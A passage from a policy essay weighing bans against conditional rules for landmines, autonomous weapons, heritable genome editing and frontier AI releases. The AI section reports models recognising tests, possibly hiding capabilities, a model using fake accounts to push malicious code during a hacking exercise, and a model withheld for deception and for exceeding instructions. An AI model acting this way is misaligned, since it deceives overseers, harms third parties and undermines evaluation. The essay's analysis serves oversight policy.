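| Everything else, including unexploded shells and anti-vehicle mines | 2,662 | 42% |
| Total | 6,279 | 100% |

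The treaty forbids improvised mines too, but armed groups make them from ordinary materials, so closing weapons factories has little effect on the supply. Manufactured mines are the best test of the ban, and casualties from them tripled between 2020 and 2024, to the highest figure since 2011.

Many victims are in countries that never joined the treaty. Two of them, Myanmar and Syria, accounted for half of the 2025 total. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely. In Syria, casualties rose by more than 50% as people went home after the fall of Assad's government, so some of the increase came from civilians entering areas that were already mined rather than from newly laid mines.

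### Did the countries that needed mines least join?

The stockpile figures may also overstate the ban's effect. Groves and Bromund, who wanted the United States to stay out of the treaty, pointed out that China, Russia, India, Pakistan and South Korea had not joined, several of which rely on mines to defend a border. If the countries that joined had little use for mines, many of the 55 million might have stayed in storage anyway. Governments were already turning against the mine trade, and 31 countries had suspended exports by 1995.

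The recent withdrawals fit this explanation. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave up mines when an invasion seemed unlikely. They left the treaty once one seemed possible, citing the security situation in their region. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. A computer simulation that Groves and Bromund describe shows why a threatened country might want mines back. An American platoon held a line of woods against a force about seven times its size. When the platoon had a minefield, the attackers lost 94% of their soldiers and never took the position. When it had none, they lost 25% and took the position every time.

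Ukraine told the United Nations that it had suspended the treaty during its war with Russia. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful because the treaty has no provision for suspension. It also reports growing signs that Ukraine used mines in 2024 and 2025. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively since 2022. The United States announced two shipments of mines to Ukraine in late 2024, despite an export moratorium dating from 1992.

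Even so, the ban probably did more than the 1996 conditions would have alone. Those conditions let an army keep every mine that met the standards and put no limit on how many it could buy. A country that has destroyed its mines and closed its production lines also needs time to start again, which gives its government longer to reconsider. Global Rift adds that for years even the large countries outside the ban mostly avoided using mines. Stigma may explain this, although some of those countries had few occasions to use them.

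The 1996 conditions and the ban now work together. The United States accepted the conditions in 1999 without joining the ban, and a country that leaves the ban is still bound by the conditions if it accepted them. In the earlier example, this combination left the least harm.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A person may still have set the target's parameters in advance.

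Software may be the only difference between a banned autonomous weapon and a permitted weapon. Two drones could have the same airframe, camera and explosive, but one shows its operator a target and waits for approval, while the other attacks as soon as it recognises the target. An inspector could take both apart without finding a difference, and an army could turn the first into the second with a software update the night before a battle.

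This removes much of what made the mine ban effective. Finding a drone doesn't prove a violation if most armies that obey the ban own the same model, as in the earlier calculation about laboratory equipment. Closing the supply chain is also harder, because cameras, processors and small aircraft have many civilian buyers, and copying software costs almost nothing.

Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatize, because there would be less evidence of their use. When a mine kills a farmer, the explosion shows that the victim set it off. After a drone strike, investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target, and the government responsible can say that an operator approved it. Investigators would need the drone's log, which only that government is likely to hold.

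A ban on autonomous weapons would still have some advantages. Companies could no longer advertise or export the weapons openly, and their engineers could refuse to work on them. An army that relied on them in secret would have to train many people, any of whom might talk. These effects would slow their spread but do little to stop a government that already had the drones and needed only to change the software.

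### A ban on some and conditions on the rest

Many governments favour a two-tier rule that bans the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable and regulates the others. The expert group's December 2025 draft follows this pattern.

| Draft rule | Tier | What an overseer would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that are incapable of complying with the laws of war | Ban | Test results from realistic combat conditions |
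| No use where the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Ban | What the commander knew before the attack |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Condition | The settings for that particular mission |
| No significant change to the mission without human intervention | Condition | The software, and a record of what it did |
| A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism | Condition | A demonstration on a working system |

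The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is harder to check than anything in the table. An operator who approves a target every two seconds is in control but may exercise very little judgement. The draft's self-destruct condition resembles the 1996 rule for mines but sets no failure rate.

The banned tier is narrow. The laws of war already forbid weapons that nobody can use lawfully, so the draft mostly applies existing law to a new technology. Campaigners want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. That would be closer to the mine ban, because it would cover a whole category of weapon, and nobody would have to prove that a given model could not be used lawfully. Whether the ban covered a particular weapon would still depend on its software, since a drone that can recognise a tank can probably be trained to recognise a soldier.

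By September 2026 the group had settled one point that the mine negotiators had also faced. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its purpose or primary function, so a government can't escape the rules by calling its weapon a surveillance drone. But the definition is hard to apply to drones that would need only a software update to meet it. If "capable" includes anything a new program could make the drone do, the definition covers a large share of military drones. If it includes only what the installed program does, an army can pass an inspection and install another program afterwards.

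### The verification objection

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that past arms control relied on physical measurements that experts could check independently. Inspectors enforcing the 1987 missile treaty, for example, measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Researchers are trying to work this out by studying the internals of the models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge their methods not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

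Inspectors could ask to read the software instead. Governments are unlikely to agree, because an enemy who knew how a weapon recognised its targets could learn to fool it. Turkey said at the September session that nothing in the group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Even an inspector who had read the code would need proof that the drones at the front were running it.

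The objection about verification is sound, but it counts against conditions at least as much as against a ban. An inspector who can't tell whether a drone needs an operator's approval also can't tell whether it will obey a time limit. The objection better supports adding rules about things that leave evidence, such as exports, field tests and the records an army must keep after an attack. A requirement to preserve tamper-evident logs could help investigators if an outside body held the codes.

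### The 2026 talks

Support for a treaty grew during the year. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 members of the CCW. On 4 September the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

The need for consensus weakened the text. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and said each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons.

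The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The 128 member states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that delays the prohibitions it wants.

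The debate over autonomous weapons resembles the one over landmines in May 1996, when CCW members had agreed conditions on mines and most campaigners wanted a ban. By Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states now support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one, about twice as many as backed a mine ban when Canada issued its invitation. Not all of the 98 want a categorical ban, but they could write a treaty outside the CCW, as the mine ban's supporters did.

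Such a treaty would be harder to sustain than the mine ban. An army without the banned mines can still use fences, artillery and mines that soldiers set off by hand. An army that keeps a human in every decision may lose to one that doesn't, if the enemy's weapons react faster or keep working when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Members would then feel the same pressure to leave as Russia's neighbours did, and they could rearm much faster because they would need new software instead of new factories. The treaty would therefore need the CCW's conditions alongside it, to bind the military powers that stayed out and any members that later left.

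## What would a ban forfeit? Heritable genome editing

Most of the countries that gave up landmines had other ways to defend their borders, but a ban on a medical technique can deprive some families of a treatment they can't replace. Even a widely obeyed ban may therefore do more harm than good. To decide whether it does, we have to measure the violations it prevents and the benefits it forfeits on the same scale.

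### Adding up both sides

Under a conditional rule, society bears the harm from violations and the cost of enforcement. Under a ban it bears both of these and also loses the benefits of lawful use. A ban is better when

*H* × (*Vc* − *Vb*) > *B* + *Eb* − *Ec*.

*H* is the harm from one violation. *Vc* and *Vb* are the expected numbers of violations under conditions and under a ban. *B* is the benefit forgone under a ban, and *Ec* and *Eb* are the costs of enforcing the conditions and the ban. The left side is the harm the ban prevents, and the right side is the ban's net cost.

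If *H* is 20, *Vc* is 6, *B* is 50, *Ec* is 15 and *Eb* is 5, the answer depends on how many violations continue under the ban.

| | The ban stops most violations | The ban stops few violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations under the ban (*Vb*) | 2 | 5 |
| Harm prevented | 20 × 4 = 80 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| Net cost of the ban | 50 + 5 − 15 = 40 | 50 + 5 − 15 = 40 |
| Better rule | Ban | Conditions |

People break the conditions six times in both columns. Even if they broke them 60 times, a ban that they broke 59 times would prevent only one violation, which would not justify the benefits it forfeits. A campaigner who lists the failures of a licensing system therefore also needs to estimate how often people would break a ban.

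*B* has to be a net figure, because people who keep to the conditions can also do harm. If lawful use does more harm than good, *B* is negative, and a ban can be better even if it prevents no violations. Much of the dispute over heritable genome editing is about whether *B* is positive yet.

### What heritable editing could offer

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts the DNA there, and the cell repairs the cut, ideally with the change scientists want. Doctors already use it on patients' body cells, for example to treat sickle cell disease, and patients don't pass those changes on to their children. Heritable genome editing changes an egg, sperm or embryo that then becomes a child, who can pass the change on. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, distinguish it from laboratory research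 that makes the same changes in embryos nobody implants.

Editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to one entrepreneur quoted in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), whereas gene therapies for living patients routinely cost millions.

But few couples need it, because fertility clinics can already test embryos for many inherited diseases and implant a healthy one. Testing doesn't help if every embryo would inherit the disease, as happens when both parents have sickle cell disease. Researchers who examined 19 single-gene disorders in 2019 estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen US births a year. A 2020 report by the US and British science academies put the number at up to 200 couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and potentially thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.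 A ban therefore forfeits little in the United States, where several of the companies are, and more in Africa.

These couples could also adopt or use donated eggs or sperm. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, pointed out in 2018 that an embryo is a possible person rather than a patient, and likened editing to infertility treatment. On that view, *B* is the value of having a healthy child genetically related to both parents, and some couples value that very highly.

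A small medical market also gives companies a reason to seek wider uses. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises the startup Preventive, would begin with the rare cases and, if editing proved safe, extend it to women who produce only a few embryos. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that editing to cure disease offered hardly any benefit over embryo testing and that the real use was enhancement, such as making children taller or smarter. Experts doubt that editing would work for traits as complex as intelligence, but customers might pay for it anyway.

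Safety is the larger obstacle. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. Newer methods are far more precise, and researchers using one of them on body cells got unintended insertions or deletions in fewer than one in 500 edits. CRISPR can also change some of an embryo's cells and not others, a problem called mosaicism. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo. If a tenth of the cells carry a bad edit and the clinic tests five at random, it has a 59% chance of missing the edit (0.9⁵).

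### The academies' conditions

Scientific academies have moved from opposing heritable editing for now towards setting conditions for its use. The organisers of a 2015 international summit said nobody should use it until scientists had settled its safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in favour. In 2017 the US National Academies accepted that it might one day be permissible for serious diseases when there was no reasonable alternative, under strict oversight and with follow-up over several generations.

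The 2020 report, by a commission with members from ten countries, would limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with little or no chance of a healthy embryo without editing. Clinics would first have to show that they could make the intended change reliably and without unwanted ones. But the commission found it "difficult to envision" how anyone could check every cell of an embryo before implanting it. Until somebody solves that problem, the condition has the same effect as a ban. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited embryos in research and now works for a biotech company, told Undark that a well-funded company could solve the problem within a few years, at least for particular diseases.

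### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had altered a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. According to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019), a court in Shenzhen found that He had forged ethics documents, recruited couples affected by HIV and implanted edited embryos without checking that the method was safe or effective. Two women became pregnant and had three children between them. The court sentenced He to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) and gave two colleagues lighter sentences.

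This violated a ban, though a weak one. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such experiments since 2003, but Zou and colleagues note that they specified no charge or sentence. The court convicted He of practising medicine illegally. In December 2020, China made implanting edited embryos a crime in its own right.

Strict conditions might not have stopped He either, since he forged his ethics approval. Other researchers knew of his plans but didn't stop him, according to Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*. A confidential way to report suspicions would help under either a ban or conditional rules, and the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed one in 2021. The WHO also planned to review progress after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no published assessment by the end of 2025.

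The authorities began to investigate only after He Jiankui's announcement. An edited child looks like any other, so if the family and the clinic both kept quiet, the edit might never be discovered. Nobody can therefore estimate *Vb* reliably.

### Laws and companies in 2026

In a 2020 survey of 96 countries cited by Zou and colleagues, none allowed heritable editing; 70 had clear policies against it, and the other 26 did not. There is no global treaty, and *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* notes that international guidelines depend on each country to implement them. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

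In July 2026, Japan passed a law that bans implanting gene-edited embryos, the step that creates a child, but allows basic research under conditions. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that anyone who implants an edited embryo in a person or an animal faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both. Scientists doing basic research must send the government their plans and wait 60 days, and the government can order changes or stop the work.

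The law takes effect in July 2027. 日本時事新聞's *ゲノム編集胚の規制法施行に向け* (2026) explains that under the existing guidelines, the government can do little more than publicise a breach. It also describes a draft guideline for other embryo research that would forbid scientists to work in any room equipped for implanting embryos. An inspector can check a room's equipment far more easily than a scientist's intentions.

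The main barrier in the United States is a clause in the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to implant edited embryos. Congress has to renew the clause every year, so it is formally a moratorium with an end date. But it doesn't specify what evidence would justify ending it, and the FDA can't examine an application even if the evidence improves.

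Companies have begun to test these limits. Undark reports that in 2025 three startups were considering embryo editing for pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics aims to prove that the potential benefits outweigh the risks. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which widen access to unapproved treatments, as a way round the federal prohibitions.

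Patent holders can partly restrict heritable genome editing. The Broad Institute, a US research centre that licenses important CRISPR methods, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes. It could sue a company, but would find it harder to reach a clinic abroad that never asked for a licence.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Since 2015, Britain has permitted another heritable change to embryos, the replacement of faulty mitochondria. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, contain a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe and often fatal disease. British doctors use a technique called pronuclear transfer. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg, and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child gets nearly all of its DNA from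 its parents but its mitochondria from the donor.

Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, decides each case separately and approves mitochondrial donation only for women who are at very high risk of passing on a serious disease and have no other option. It had approved 35 patients by July 2025. That month, *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported that 22 women had begun or completed the procedure and that eight children had been born, all healthy. Newcastle Hospitals, which treated the women, says four of the children are girls, who could pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children.

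Several features make these conditions easy to enforce, and heritable editing has only some of them.

| Feature | Mitochondrial donation in Britain | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | One licensed clinic, in Newcastle | Many fertility clinics could learn to inject CRISPR with the sperm |
| Other uses | Few, because it swaps one set of mitochondria for another | Many, including attempts at enhancement |
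| Records | The regulator collects data on every licensed treatment and has records of donors and births since 1991 | The same in a well-regulated country, perhaps none in a clinic abroad |
| Traces in the child | Mitochondria that match the donor's and not the mother's | A changed gene that may look natural unless someone also tests the parents |

The clinic would also lose a lot by cheating, because it depends on its licence and its doctors want to publish their results. If violations are close to zero, even a perfect ban would prevent almost nothing, and it would have forfeited all eight births.

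Eight births at one clinic are still a small test, and the British system has never had to control dozens of competing companies. It was also slow to report results. Scientific American notes that the public learned of the first births from a newspaper in 2023, with few details about the children's health. BioNews' *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* reports that doctors monitored the children closely for their first 18 months, which is too short to rule out later problems. Some children also have low levels of their mother's faulty mitochondria, so outside experts quoted in AusSMC's *First babies born in the UK through mitochondrial donation* say the treatment reduces risk but is not a perfect cure.

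Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022 (Davis, 2025, *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation*). Other countries could also apply the British conditions to heritable editing, but they would need to limit it to a few clinics and list the permitted diseases in a statute.

### The case for permission

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives a general reason to prefer permission. It models a choice between two technologies that might each be harmful, where people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that one of them is harmful at 50%. If half the economy uses that technology for a period and no harm appears, the estimate falls to a third. If nobody uses it, the estimate stays at 50%. A ban therefore forfeits knowledge as well as benefits, and Gans found that making companies pay for any harm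 they cause often works better than a ban.

The model fits heritable editing poorly. Scientists can learn a lot from animals and from embryos they never implant. Harm to an edited child might take decades to appear, so a few years without visible harm would prove little. Liability also requires a defendant who can pay, and a startup may no longer exist by the time the child's own children fall ill.

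Supporters of permission also warn that a ban sends research abroad, as happened with mitochondrial donation. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor announced the birth of a boy after carrying out the procedure in Mexico, out of reach of American rules. If a ban moves treatments abroad without preventing them, *Vb* should include those treatments. But strict conditions can also send work abroad, since a company that wants to sell enhancement would not stay for a licence limited to a dozen births a year. In both cases, it would help if more countries adopted the same rule.

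The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If governments must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, they can neither permit a risky technology nor ban it, because a ban can also cause serious harm. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they overlook the risks on one side. With heritable editing, they might picture a child harmed by a bad edit and forget a child born with sickle cell disease. Vincent and Jane similarly objected to the "paralysis" of doing nothing when unsure, and wanted rules that let society back out later.

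Sunstein's argument refutes a blanket precautionary principle but not every precaution, and he accepted special care against catastrophic risks. Collingridge's advice to favour correctable decisions also applies, because a government can lift a ban next year but nobody can remove an edited gene from a family that has inherited it.

That asymmetry is weaker here than for mirror bacteria, because edited genes spread only when people have children. A parent with one edited copy passes it to half of their children on average. If each carrier has two children, the expected number of carriers stays the same from one generation to the next. A mistake in three children would be permanent but would not spread widely through the population.

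### When a moratorium beats both

A moratorium is useful when people can learn what they need to know while it lasts. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being safe, and permitting it now would produce a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is not. A pause would show whether it is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 70.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
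|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 | −20 |
| Ban permanently | Nothing gained or lost | 0 |
| Pause, then permit only if safe | 0.6 × 70 | 42 |

The pause loses its advantage if it produces no evidence, since the government then faces the same choice when the pause ends. Pausing is also worse than permitting now if the technology is already very likely to be safe. At a 95% chance of safety, permitting now is worth 85 and pausing about 67.

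In 2019, a group of scientists called for a moratorium of about five years on heritable genome editing. Each country would pledge voluntarily, and laboratory research would continue. Time reported that a country that wanted to go ahead afterwards would share its plans with others, preferably two years in advance. Alta Charo saw "no real daylight, only a dictionary" between this proposal and the academies' earlier statements. Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He Jiankui, who acted in secret and against a clear consensus. They were probably right that a voluntary pledge would not have deterred him, though a criminal penalty might have been a stronger deterrent.

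In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes enforcing it with measures including stronger national prohibitions, denial of funding and academic credit to violators, and limits on access to equipment and materials. The groups have a stake in this, because many of their members develop treatments for living patients and fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage the whole field, but they may still be right about the risks.

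They have said two different things about when the ban should end. The May statement sets a ten-year period. In November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) said that heritable editing must remain off-limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical need and proof of safety over several generations, starting with monkeys or other primates. Macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so following edited animals until their grandchildren are born would take roughly ten years. If the studies start late, the ten-year period could end before they produce that proof.

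Supporters of a moratorium may also expect different results from it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* predicts that careful deliberation will lead to a permanent ban. China's 2024 guidelines forbid clinical research now but would allow it to be considered once scientists have resolved the safety questions and there is broad social consensus. Neither names a person or body to decide when the moratorium should end.

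A moratorium with better exit conditions is the best choice for heritable editing for now. Most couples at risk can use embryo testing while they wait, and laboratory work can continue without pregnancies. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports that scientists have now edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, where a successful edit could reach every later cell. The exit conditions should specify a scientific panel, the error rate it would accept, a way to detect mosaicism, and a review date, so that the ban doesn't continue merely because nobody has looked at the evidence. If the panel were satisfied, a legislature could decide whether to license a few clinics for a short list of diseases.

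### Where the formula fails

Some harms have no agreed unit. If editing became common, parents might feel pressure to use it, and people with inherited disabilities might face more prejudice. A regulator can't measure these effects but can work out how large they would have to be to justify a ban. In the first example, a ban forfeits 40 units of benefit and prevents four violations, so it is worthwhile if each violation does more than 10 units of harm. If it prevents only one, that violation would have to do more than 40. Judging whether a harm exceeds a threshold is often easier than putting a number on it.

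The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. A ban on heritable editing might seem to forfeit little worldwide even if most of the loss fell on families with sickle cell disease in Africa, who have little influence over the academies and companies that shape the debate.

Other people object to weighing benefits against harms at all. Some hold that nobody may alter a future person's genes without that person's consent, whatever the benefit. Others hold that the state may not weigh a couple's freedom to have children against other people's fears. Someone who believes in either right will not give it up over a result of 80 against 40. A legislature therefore has to decide which rights it recognises before it compares harms and benefits, and use the formula only to choose among rules that respect those rights.

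Multiplying probability by loss is least reliable for very small chances of enormous loss. If a ban would cause a loss of 40 but halve the probability of a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000,000, it is worthwhile when that probability is 1 in 10,000 but not when it is 1 in 100,000. For a disaster that has never happened, experts may be unable to tell those two probabilities apart. The decision then has to rest on evidence about how the disaster would happen, as it does for mirror bacteria.

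## Applying the test to the release of AI models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already work under a conditional rule. They may deploy a model if tests show that its dangerous capabilities are below a threshold, or if its safeguards make up for them. One threshold might be the point at which a model could give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon.

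OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. The release therefore depended on OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards were adequate.

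A developer can offer a model as a hosted service, use it only inside the company, or publish its weights (the numbers that training produces). A safeguard that works for one kind of deployment may be useless for another, so each has to be judged separately.

### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | What the developer must do | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Test the model against the company's own thresholds and apply its own safeguards | None, unless a law makes the framework binding |
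| EU AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

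None of these rules requires developers to get official approval before release. Developers set most of the thresholds and judge the results themselves. The EU code asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the code doesn't define the term and that experts disagree about what it means. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor part might fail, but people use AI models for almost anything, so nobody can make such a list for them.

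California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, but they may rewrite them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility. Calvin also criticised deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company that spends on that scale.

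The seven questions should apply to a stronger rule, which governments could build from existing parts. A regulator would set the thresholds, outside evaluators would test each model before the company's staff use it and again before release, and the regulator could stop either step. Anthropic has already accepted much of the necessary access. In October 2026 it began giving six people from METR, an independent evaluation group, nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But the power to stop a release is mostly missing. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped can act on its findings.

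### What a passed test proves

Tests provide better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that completes a simulated cyberattack has the skill, but one that fails may still have it. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it may have performed below its ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists hidden capabilities among the limitations of its argument.

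Good behaviour is even harder to establish because models increasingly recognise tests. Nolan's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. Forkast reports that the testing group Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated.

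When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though this doesn't prove that it behaves worse there. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test tasks without deceiving anyone. If it behaves the same way in ordinary use, testers can be about 95% confident that it deceives people in fewer than 3 tasks per 1,000. If it recognised a random 41% of the tests and the testers discard those results, 590 remain and the upper limit rises to about 5 per 1,000.

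Models probably recognize some tests more easily than others. A scenario that tempts a model to commit a serious crime looks less like ordinary work than a request to fix a spreadsheet. Testers may therefore lose the results they need most, which would be a greater loss than if models recognized tests at random.

Good test results can be hard to interpret, as a disagreement in October 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push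 Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report was also mixed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training, so their reassurance will weaken as models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's own account. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

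METR had much more access for its next study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk from AI that automates AI research was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If evaluators with that much access can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is an unreliable trigger for a legal duty.

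The public can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. States face the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control. A regulator bound to secrecy could see the evidence without passing it to competitors, much as chemical weapons inspectors protect trade secrets.

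Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection is strong for that risk but weaker for misuse by people, because testers can at least measure how much a model helps someone with a hacking task.

### The model OpenAI did not release

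On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it withheld the model because it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. The problem was therefore the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous skill.

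This is good evidence that a company will sometimes keep a condition that costs it money. It doesn't show how many models with similar faults passed the tests. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. A company facing a year's delay would have much more to gain by passing a doubtful model. It would also be the only judge of the result. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision.

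### Offering a model as a hosted service

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can record each request, which makes forbidden use much easier to see than with spyware, and can refuse the request or close the account. Some requests are ambiguous, because a company's security staff and a criminal may ask for help with the same software flaw. The developer can handle some of these cases by checking who the customer is.

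Amodei says that Anthropic has detected and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If so, the chokepoint works at least some of the time, and some people are trying to get past it.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Suppose a service receives 100 dangerous requests a year and its classifier stops 99 of them. If the classifier fails completely for one month, about nine get through instead of one. Outside auditors could shorten such failures by sending test requests, as regulators could with DNA suppliers.

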